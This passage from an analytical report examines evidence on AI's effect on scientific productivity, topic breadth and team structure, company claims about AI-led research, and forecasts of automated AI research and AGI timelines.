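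*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the general problem that an agent can follow a correct procedure, obtain a genuine measurement and still explain it in a way the data do not support. A laboratory test also cannot show that an idea is new.

Laboratory results are much harder to check than mathematical ones. Anyone with the files can easily repeat the Lean check of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. To repeat the vorinostat experiment, another laboratory would have to grow its own miniature livers, and its result would carry some uncertainty. It would then have to judge whether a cluster of cells without an immune system behaves enough like a liver, just as someone checking a formal proof has to judge whether the right statement was formalised.

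The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology shows how much work it takes to check laboratory results. It set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough to repeat them without asking the authors for details. By 2021 the project had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, and the effects it measured were typically 85 percent smaller than the original ones. People had done all of the original work, so unreliable results were a problem before AI systems began to add to them.

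The published tests of Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos come from their developers and the developers' partners. Repeating these tests independently would be more useful than producing another list of promising candidates, but it is slow, and researchers get little credit for it.

Unreliable papers also affect the hypotheses these systems produce, because the systems learn what is plausible from the literature. One of Peltz's two targets had looked promising in the literature because drugs against it had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment. Targeting it had no effect in the human miniature livers. Either the mice or the miniature livers are a poor guide to patients, and reading more papers will not show which of them is.

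## What has happened where researchers already use AI

Most scientists who use AI use it for tasks like polishing a draft with a chatbot or training a program to sort medical images, rather than running an AI scientist system. Both uses leave traces in published papers, so they can be studied on a very large scale. But these scientists were not assigned AI at random, and early adopters may already have been more productive or more willing to change subject than their colleagues. In a simple comparison, these existing differences would look like effects of AI.

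### Language models in preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. These were posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for the social sciences and law).

To find likely users of language models, the researchers measured how often each word appeared in abstracts written before 2023. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured the word frequencies again. A later abstract was probably written with a model's help if its word frequencies are closer to those of the rewritten abstracts than to those of the originals.

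Detecting AI use from word choice works better for large groups of papers than for single papers, and the method needs updating as models change. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked words in 2.5 million full papers and found that use of "delve", a well-known sign of ChatGPT's style, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

Kusumegi and colleagues assumed that an author adopted AI at the time of their first flagged preprint. They compared the author's monthly output before and after that point with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI. Relative to those authors, adopters' output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN. The researchers left out the core AI subjects, where output was growing quickly anyway.

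Comparing authors with their own past removes lasting differences between people, such as talent or a well-funded laboratory, but not differences in timing. The detector can identify an AI user only when that person posts a paper, and people post more papers in productive spells. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written abstracts, an author who posts ten papers without using AI has about a 40 percent chance of being flagged at least once. Some apparent adoptions of AI may therefore only mark the start of a busy year. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their estimates vary with the detection method, but the increase remains in every version they tried.

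The increase was largest for people who probably find English hardest to write. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 40.0 percent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but the pattern suggests that the models mainly saved time on writing. Writing up results is only part of the work of discovery, and the data end before agents that run experiments became common.

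### What users read and cite

After adopting language models, authors cited 11.9 percent more books. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had slightly fewer citations. This counts against the worry that language models would send everyone to the same famous papers. But AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that the team analysed only citations it could confirm as real, so the results exclude any references a model invented.

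Another part of the study comes closer to separating the effect of the tool from differences in who chooses to use it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which added GPT-4 to its search engine. Using records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers, Kusumegi and colleagues compared visitors from Bing with visitors from Google. After the release, Bing users opened 26.3 percent more books than expected from the comparison, along with newer and less-cited papers. Not all of these people had chosen to adopt a chatbot, which reduces the problem of self-selection, but the records don't show who used the chatbot or read what they opened.

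### Why polished prose no longer signals quality

Reviewers have often treated skilled writing as a rough sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is, reversing the Flesch readability score to measure how complex the writing was. Among preprints without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but the reverse was true among AI-assisted preprints.

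Preprints can fail to reach a journal for many reasons, including lack of time. The researchers therefore checked the result against review scores for all 7,243 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found the same reversal.

The likely reason is that fluent, complicated prose used to take effort and some command of the subject, and now anyone can get it from a model. Selection may also contribute, since researchers with weak results may rely most on a model. Heavy editing would then be a sign of a weak paper rather than the cause of its weakness. Either way, a reviewer can trust the prose less. The reversal does not show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average, because it compares them only with one another.

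### More papers to review

The ICLR submissions received about 28,000 reports, or nearly four each, so at that rate another thousand submissions would require almost 4,000 more. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers are losing a shortcut as the number of papers grows, and may fall back on authors' reputations and institutions. That would hurt many of the people the models have helped to publish.

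Bekkerman and colleagues did not measure how long reviewers spend, and the best available substitute is the number of papers. They found that growth in computer science and physics papers sped up after 2022. In mathematics, there was little growth outside Asia. The number of health and life sciences papers also jumped in 2023, but that looks more like a recovery from the pandemic.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted AI each wrote more papers. When the number of papers grows faster than the number of researchers, each reviewer has more to check. Reviewers' workload has therefore probably increased, but by an unknown amount, and some reviewers may be saving time by using AI themselves.

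### AI as a research instrument

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied the use of AI as a research method in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. The papers came from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A trained language model read the titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI this way, and its decisions agreed well with those of human experts.

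It found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. Most used techniques older than ChatGPT, such as neural networks that recognise images. The findings therefore provide little evidence about chatbots, although the early data from the chatbot era show trends in the same direction.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for the others.

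These gaps are too large to treat as effects of AI. The study's career analysis counts anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user. If the output figures use the same rule, part of the gap is automatic, because someone who writes fifty papers has more chances to include an AI paper than someone who writes five. Hao and colleagues found that the advantages persisted among scientists with similar early careers, and they infer that AI itself contributes. That comparison helps account for differences in starting position, but they concede that they cannot fully establish cause.

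### A narrower range of topics

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, placing papers on similar subjects close together. They took 1,000 AI papers from a field, found the centre of the group, and measured the distance to the farthest paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here KE is the "knowledge extent", pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the centre. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times, and did the same for papers that didn't use AI. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

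Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of science's focus, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. The 4.63 percent is a gap between two equal-sized groups of papers, not a decline over time. A method used in fewer than one paper in a hundred could hardly have narrowed all of science by that much. AI papers may also be closer together partly because their abstracts describe similar methods.

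Their best explanation for the clustering is the availability of data. AI papers were most common where data were plentiful, while a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. This suggests that the clustering comes more from AI's need for data than from the kind of researcher who adopts it. As more scientists take up AI, questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, could lose attention.

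The other main result is that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another less when that work was an AI paper. Their "follow-on engagement", the share of possible citations among them that exist, was 22 percent lower. If *n* papers cite the earlier work, they could cite one another at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 times. Five papers therefore allow ten citations, and two actual ones give a score of 20 percent.

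Hao and colleagues see this as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular problem without building on each other's results. A more favourable reading is that people in separate fields may be borrowing the same method and have no reason to cite one another. Consistent with this, the papers that cite an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those that cite other work.

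### Do researchers become broader or narrower?

Individual researchers who use language models seem to be broadening the range of their work, though much of the difference in breadth between them and other researchers existed before they used the models. This is compatible with the clustering of AI papers. If ten biologists who study different animals all take up image analysis, each one's work becomes broader, but their papers become more alike.

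The most direct evidence comes from *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 percent in 2022 to 35.5 percent in 2025, well above the earlier trend. The average number of fields a scientist published in rose from 2.3 to 2.8.

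Some of this increase could come from how Zheng and colleagues chose their sample. It included only people with at least three papers from 2023 to 2025 in one database, which favours people who were productive in those years. People who publish more also have more chances to enter a new field. The increase remained after adjusting for the number of papers, so it is probably real, but the end of pandemic restrictions and changes in funding could still explain part of it.

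Zheng and colleagues compared 244,062 authors whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing with 211,911 whose papers showed almost none. They matched the two groups on career stage, field, type of country and productivity. The first group already worked in more fields before 2023, and the gap then widened. The researchers call this "selection-plus-reinforcement", meaning that adventurous scientists are more likely to adopt AI and may then become more adventurous with its help.

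The distance between scientists' new papers and their earlier work grew most among those with long careers and barely changed among junior scientists. If language models had made it much easier to learn a new field, junior scientists should have gained the most freedom to change fields. They may be able to do so but unwilling to risk it before they have a permanent job. Publishing in a field also does not show that someone has learned it.

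Science as a whole has not clearly narrowed since 2022. Zheng and colleagues found that papers in the major fields had become more evenly spread across topics. Bekkerman and colleagues compared the vocabulary of random pairs of papers and found no change in physics or mathematics. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, long before ChatGPT. Biomedical papers appeared to converge sharply after 2022, but most of the apparent convergence came from standard passages, such as those about licences and authors' roles.

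The flat lines in physics and mathematics are weaker evidence than they seem. The measure runs from 0 for identical vocabulary to 1 for no overlap, and two random papers score close to 1, so a modest shift towards fashionable topics might barely change the average.

### Smaller teams or different ones

According to Hao and colleagues, papers that used AI as a method had 1.33 fewer authors on average, a difference of 19 percent. Most of the difference was in junior members. Teams that used AI had 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 on teams that didn't, and 3.58 established members, compared with 4.01.

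AI may be doing work that junior researchers used to do. But a project that analyses existing data needs fewer people than one that runs a laboratory, with or without AI, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. If the first is right, fewer newcomers will learn research by taking part in it.

Bekkerman and colleagues found that teams across science kept growing at about their previous pace through 2025, except in computer science papers from Asia, where growth sped up. Their data end before most of the 2026 rise in solo papers that Alsudais and Contaldi reported. Both findings could also be true at once, because average team size can rise while solo papers multiply if the remaining teams get larger.

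The division of work inside teams has changed slightly. Zheng and colleagues analyzed 137,120 multi-author papers whose contribution statements assign each author roles from a standard list. The average author had 4.78 roles in 2022 and 4.56 in 2025, and co-authors shared fewer roles. More papers listed software and validation roles.

Among heavy AI users, the range of a scientist's papers also depended less on the range of their collaborators' fields, and this link weakened further after 2022. In some of this work, scientists may be using a model in place of a specialist colleague. However, the statements include only what authors chose to report, and nearly all came from one family of journals.

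### AI-led work at AI companies

AI companies can observe AI use directly instead of inferring it from written text. They are also the most favourable setting for AI use, because their staff build the tools, have plenty of computing power and do much of their work in code.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate is for August, and the figure for February was below 1 percent. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company arrived at it:

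1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 headings, of which 378 were the most detailed kinds of task.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated each one on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement.

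At AL4, where AI is counted as leading, the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of it.

The method is more systematic than Anthropic's earlier approach. In early 2026, the company's judgement about automation rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. But the new method has Claude assess its own contribution, and the result depends on how the company divides work into tasks. If a project consisted of nine routine tasks led by a model and one decision about what to study, AI would lead 90 percent of the tasks, even if the project's success depended almost entirely on the decision.

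OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 workdays of agent work for each human workday at the company. It also says OpenAI has achieved an AI "research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

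Such descriptions can leave out important details. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a brief instruction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* adds an employee's clarification that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training, and that Sol adapted them and ran the job. The employee still estimated that this saved two researchers about two weeks, which is substantial, but the time was saved on carrying out a known procedure.

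### Code written and research done

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the share had already passed 80 percent in May.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, when Claude was writing a large majority of Anthropic's code, the company judged its AI research to be significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. If writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time, a model that did all of it instantly would make the project only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60 percent of the work would remain. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

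The share of code written by AI also includes lines that nobody would have written before. Staff may run ten experiments where they used to run two, and the extra eight may be less useful. OpenAI's use of computing power for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, but the company acknowledges that such figures do not directly measure research progress.

All these numbers describe who or what supplies the research effort, in Bloom and colleagues' terms, and none of them measures the results. A company could produce several important ideas in a year or none, whatever share of its work AI led.

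One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research judgement. It compares Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude did at least as well as the researcher in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. A person had already chosen each project, though, so the test does not cover choosing a research question.

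*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single number can measure how far AI has taken over AI research. It recommends that companies combine several measures, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the budget goes to capital instead of labour, and randomised trials that compare people with AI. Such trials would be the most useful addition, because they could separate what the tools contribute from what their users would have achieved anyway. The companies also have reasons to make the pace look fast, since they sell these models and some of their leaders want rules to slow development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules on the same weekend the company published its account.

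## Surveys and forecasts of AI researchers

People have predicted that machines would soon do research since the field of AI began. Early predictions were decades too optimistic, while several recent ones were too cautious.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, published four forecasts for the next ten years in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, including that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They had some reason for confidence, because their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics, although those theorems were already known.

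How far off the forecast was depends on how "important" is interpreted. The computer that helped with the four-colour theorem in 1976 only checked cases in a proof that people had devised. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, though few mathematicians outside algebra had been waiting for the answer. The AI-written proofs of 2026 are important under any interpretation. The forecast was therefore 28 years too early if the Robbins proof counts as important, and 58 years too early if it does not.

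In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine before 2000. His argument is about what would follow once the machine existed, so the missed date does not refute it. A weaker point is the assumption that improvements keep coming. Each machine might be better at research than the last and still make slower progress, if the difficulty of finding further improvements grew faster than the machines' ability to find them.

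### Surveys of AI specialists

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of them responded. The median forecast was about 34 years until AI matched the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and about 43 years until it could routinely come up with and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Respondents expected the automation of AI research to take decades longer.

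The forecast date for the Putnam contest was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. The forecast about journal theorems is harder to judge because it covered coming up with theorems as well as proving them. AI systems have proved theorems far more important than most in those journals, but people posed nearly all of the problems.

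Answers to these surveys also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was about every *occupation*, the 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two questions describe almost the same situation. A single date from such a survey is therefore a poor guide to what researchers believe.

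### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. One question was about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

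The institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than a year later. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60 percent chance is about 6 percent a year, so most of the panel should have been surprised, though an early success doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

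Software forecasts had a similar problem. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

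These misses are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI on problems with clear answers. They are much weaker evidence about open-ended research, where there has been no comparable series of surprises. A forecaster who made every date earlier by the same amount would be assuming that the two kinds of work progress together.

### A Nobel-level discovery by 2030

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in October 2026, compared the expectations of the company's employees with those of the public. It found that 91 percent of Anthropic employees who responded and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey questioned 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August. One of the researchers, Charles Jones, had also worked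 on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it will improve. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

Neither Anthropic's staff nor the public gives a neutral estimate. The staff have seen more of the technology than almost anyone, sometimes before its release. But people who expect little from AI are less likely to join an AI company, and many of the staff stand to gain financially if the company succeeds. The public has less at stake in any one company's success, but most people have never watched an AI agent attempt a research project.

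"Nobel-level discovery" is also vague. The 2024 chemistry prize went partly to two of AlphaFold's developers, so someone could argue that AI had already contributed to a Nobel-winning achievement. A stricter reader might require a machine to choose the question as well as answer it. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, where AI's best results are. A discovery that deserved a prize might not be recognized as prizeworthy by 2030, because Nobel committees often wait decades to see how important a result is.

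### A more distant milestone

The institute's panel gave much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it used a demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specifies a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
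- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

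The 2050 date therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two median answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20 percent by 2039. This is approximate, because medians from a group don't multiply exactly, but by this estimate AGI becomes more likely than not sometime after 2050.

The panel has less financial interest in rapid progress than an AI company does, but it has other weaknesses. Superforecasters mostly earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months, which may not help them predict a date 20 years away. Some experts may find it hard to believe that a machine could soon do what took them years to learn. The answer also depends on a future vote, so a change in how panellists understand "AGI" could move the date even if the technology did not change.

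### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

OpenAI's forecasts are also targets it is spending money to meet. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

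On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. Some of the intern's well-defined tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI was judging its success by a standard it had written.

The objection is fair, but the claim is modest enough to be believable. OpenAI also published data on the limits of its agents. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents needed more steering on more complex tasks, so tasks lasting several days probably required at least as much help. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

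The second target is much more ambitious. Fortune (2026) says the planned system could set its own research questions, though OpenAI says humans would still supervise it. Completing well-defined tasks is weak evidence of an ability to choose good questions, so meeting the first deadline would give little reason to expect OpenAI to meet the second. Chan and colleagues note that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", a forecast too vague to check.

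### Automated AI research by 2028

In spring 2026 Clark put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor without people. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. Doing this with the leading models would be harder, because they cost far more and depend on many skilled people.

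Clark relies heavily on trends in test results, such as METR's estimate of the longest software tasks that models complete with 50 percent success. He cites growth from tasks that take humans about 30 seconds in 2022 to tasks that take about 12 hours in early 2026. That is between ten and eleven doublings, or one roughly every four months. If the trend continued, task length would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the second half of 2028.

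This makes Clark's date understandable, but the date depends on the trend continuing for another seven doublings, and the trend concerns tasks that models complete only half the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 percent success, far below the 12 hours that an earlier model reached at 50 percent. A project with many such steps could fail often unless the system noticed and corrected its mistakes. METR's tasks also have outcomes that can be defined in advance, and agents have done much worse on research without such outcomes.

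Clark says he reached his conclusion reluctantly, and he doubts that society is ready for it. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he also has a stake in how it is received, since a belief that AI will soon improve itself could attract investors and support for regulation. This is a reason to examine his evidence closely, but it does not make his estimate wrong.

### What divides the forecasters

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research in July 2025, with people from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

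- *Explosion.* AI takes over a growing share of the work. A 20 percent boost to productivity becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold, and faster progress soon removes any bottleneck.
- *Fizzle.* The share of automated work grows in the same way, but the research yields too little improvement to keep the process going, and AI's abilities level off.
- *Amdahl's law.* AI automates some activities, such as coding, but not others, such as devising new research programmes. The remaining human work limits overall speed.
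- *Expanding pie.* Whenever AI takes over an activity, further progress turns out to require new contributions that only people can make.

Someone who expects an explosion will find Clark's estimate reasonable or even cautious. In the other three pictures, AI could write nearly all of a company's code while people remain necessary, though in a fizzle people might be unnecessary and progress still slow. Figures on the share of code that AI writes therefore cannot show which picture is right.

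Other evidence also fits either view. At the time of the workshop, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting rapid progress could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, the optimist expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The sceptic replies that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and assess, so the remaining ones will be harder.

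Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to generating ideas, and finally to strategy and leadership. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or for strategy and leadership. Epoch AI has since measured idea generation by testing whether agents could invent a training method, and the agents did poorly. Strategy is harder to test, and Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data on it until shortly before full automation.

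One remedy is to have forecasters commit to an interpretation before they see the evidence. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, who predicted how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, but committing in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

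Workshop participants also disagreed about what automated AI research would mean for other sciences. A system might be very good at improving AI and still need large amounts of new data to learn chemistry or medicine. In many fields, researchers also have to wait for the result of one experiment before starting the next. If these limits are severe, both forecasts could be right, with Clark's milestone arriving in 2028 and the panel's AGI in 2050. If the limits are mild, the two events should happen close together, which would mean at least one of the forecasts is badly wrong.

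### P versus NP

Two experts can also interpret the same results differently when neither is talking about AI companies. Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both study computational complexity and believe that P ≠ NP, the unproved claim that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

On 25 November, two days after the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), kept to an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." He did so although he had called VP ≠ VNP the year's most important result in complexity theory, at least for the moment.

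Aaronson changed his mind after a run of AI successes in his field, while Fortnow sees no good approach to P versus NP. Fortnow's caution has a technical basis, since researchers have proved that several broad families of methods cannot settle the problem, and VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved a month after Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as a rough date for further progress, which shows the risk of assuming that a problem will stay unsolved because nobody has an approach to it. But that proof seems to have combined existing tools, so it is a weaker guide to P versus NP if that problem needs an entirely new kind of tool. The recent record favors Aaronson, but nobody knows whether existing tools are enough to settle P versus NP.

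Fortnow's prediction is easier to test than Aaronson's, because a proof next year would show that it was wrong. Aaronson gave no date for "not far", so another ten years without a proof would count against his prediction but would not disprove it.

### Which researcher, and by when

Much of the variation in current forecast dates comes from differences in what the system has to do. The table sorts the main forecasts by the three levels of researcher (assistant, executor and agenda-setter).

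| Milestone | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined tasks of up to a few days, under human direction (OpenAI) | Assistant, or executor of small projects | September 2026, which OpenAI says it met |
| A system that sets its own research questions (Fortune, on OpenAI's target) | Agenda-setter | March 2028 |
| A system that could build its own successor without people (Clark) | Executor of one very large project | At least 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
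| Able to make a Nobel-level discovery (Sacher and colleagues) | Not specified | By 2030, according to 91 percent of Anthropic staff and 39 percent of US adults |
| Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute) | Executor in every field, and possibly agenda-setter | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

Clark's milestone needs less originality than it might seem to, because the goal, a better AI model, is already set and he thinks methodical engineering can achieve most of it. The panel's definition is broader, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay meeting it by years. But that definition does not clearly require a system that can set a research agenda. It allows a system to fail at 10 percent of the tasks in each occupation, and for a scientist, those tasks could include choosing what to study.

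OpenAI's March 2028 target is the only one in the table that clearly requires an AI system to choose its own questions. It will also be the hardest to verify by that date, because outsiders would need longer to judge whether the system's questions were worth asking than to check whether it works without instructions.

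## Economic models of research done by machines

Economists usually describe the production of ideas with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research in a form equivalent to

new ideas per year = k · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas so far.
- R is research effort, whether it comes from people or machines.
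- λ allows for duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double them.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.
- k is a constant for how productive research is in general.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = k · R^λ / A^β

Bloom and colleagues measured this β at 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the US economy. Suppose λ is 1 and technology doubles. Keeping the same growth rate then takes about 15 percent more research effort if β is 0.2, and eight times as much if β is 3. With β at 3, the second doubling of technology takes eight times as much work as the first, so growth slows if effort stays fixed.

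If machines increased research effort, R, a hundredfold and kept it there, growth would at first be 100 times faster. It would then slow as technology advanced. With β at 3, growth would return to its original rate once technology had improved 4.6-fold. With β at 0.2, technology could improve ten-billion-fold before that happened. The same machines could therefore speed up progress for much longer in some fields than in others.

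In both cases, discoveries take more and more effort. Machines make each unit of effort cheaper, so a result could take more work than before and still cost less.

### Training once and copying

The equation does not show why ideas get harder to find. Growth can slow by the same amount whether researchers have more to learn before they can contribute (the burden of knowledge) or the easiest ideas have already been found (fishing out). Machines could remove the first cause without affecting the second.

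Benjamin Jones observes that people can easily hand over their equipment but not their knowledge. A trained AI model is more like equipment in this respect, because its developers can copy it along with everything it has learned.

In the earlier example of the circle of knowledge, the members of each team learned the whole circle between them. If 1,000 separate teams work in the field, people have to learn the circle 1,000 times, and their successors have to learn it again. Developers can train an AI system on the whole circle once and then copy the system.

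| | Depth | People per team | Units learned by 1,000 teams | Units learned by one copied system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 2 | 20,000 | 20 |
| After productivity doubles | 80 | 4 | 80,000 | 80 |

Developers must still train the system further as the field deepens, but they can spread that cost over every copy. Each copy also knows the whole circle, so it can carry out an idea without colleagues. The burden of knowledge then no longer appears in the formula for long-run growth. With the values used earlier, and no fishing out, the same growth in research effort would produce 50 percent faster progress.

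Two of the assumptions behind this are generous. The first is that a machine can learn the whole circle, although some of what researchers know has never been written down. The second is that copies duplicate each other's work no more than people do. But copies of one model have the same training, and the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment soon settled on similar ideas unless people gave them different starting directions. A thousand copies may therefore add much less than a thousand researchers with different backgrounds.

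If research is getting harder because of fishing out, copying an AI system's training would not remove the difficulty. A newcomer who already knew everything would still face the harder problems left by earlier researchers. Progress would then require more effort or more productive effort. Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar rose, which is a reason to doubt that fishing out is strong across the whole economy, but it could still be strong in particular fields.

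### AI as a guide through combinations

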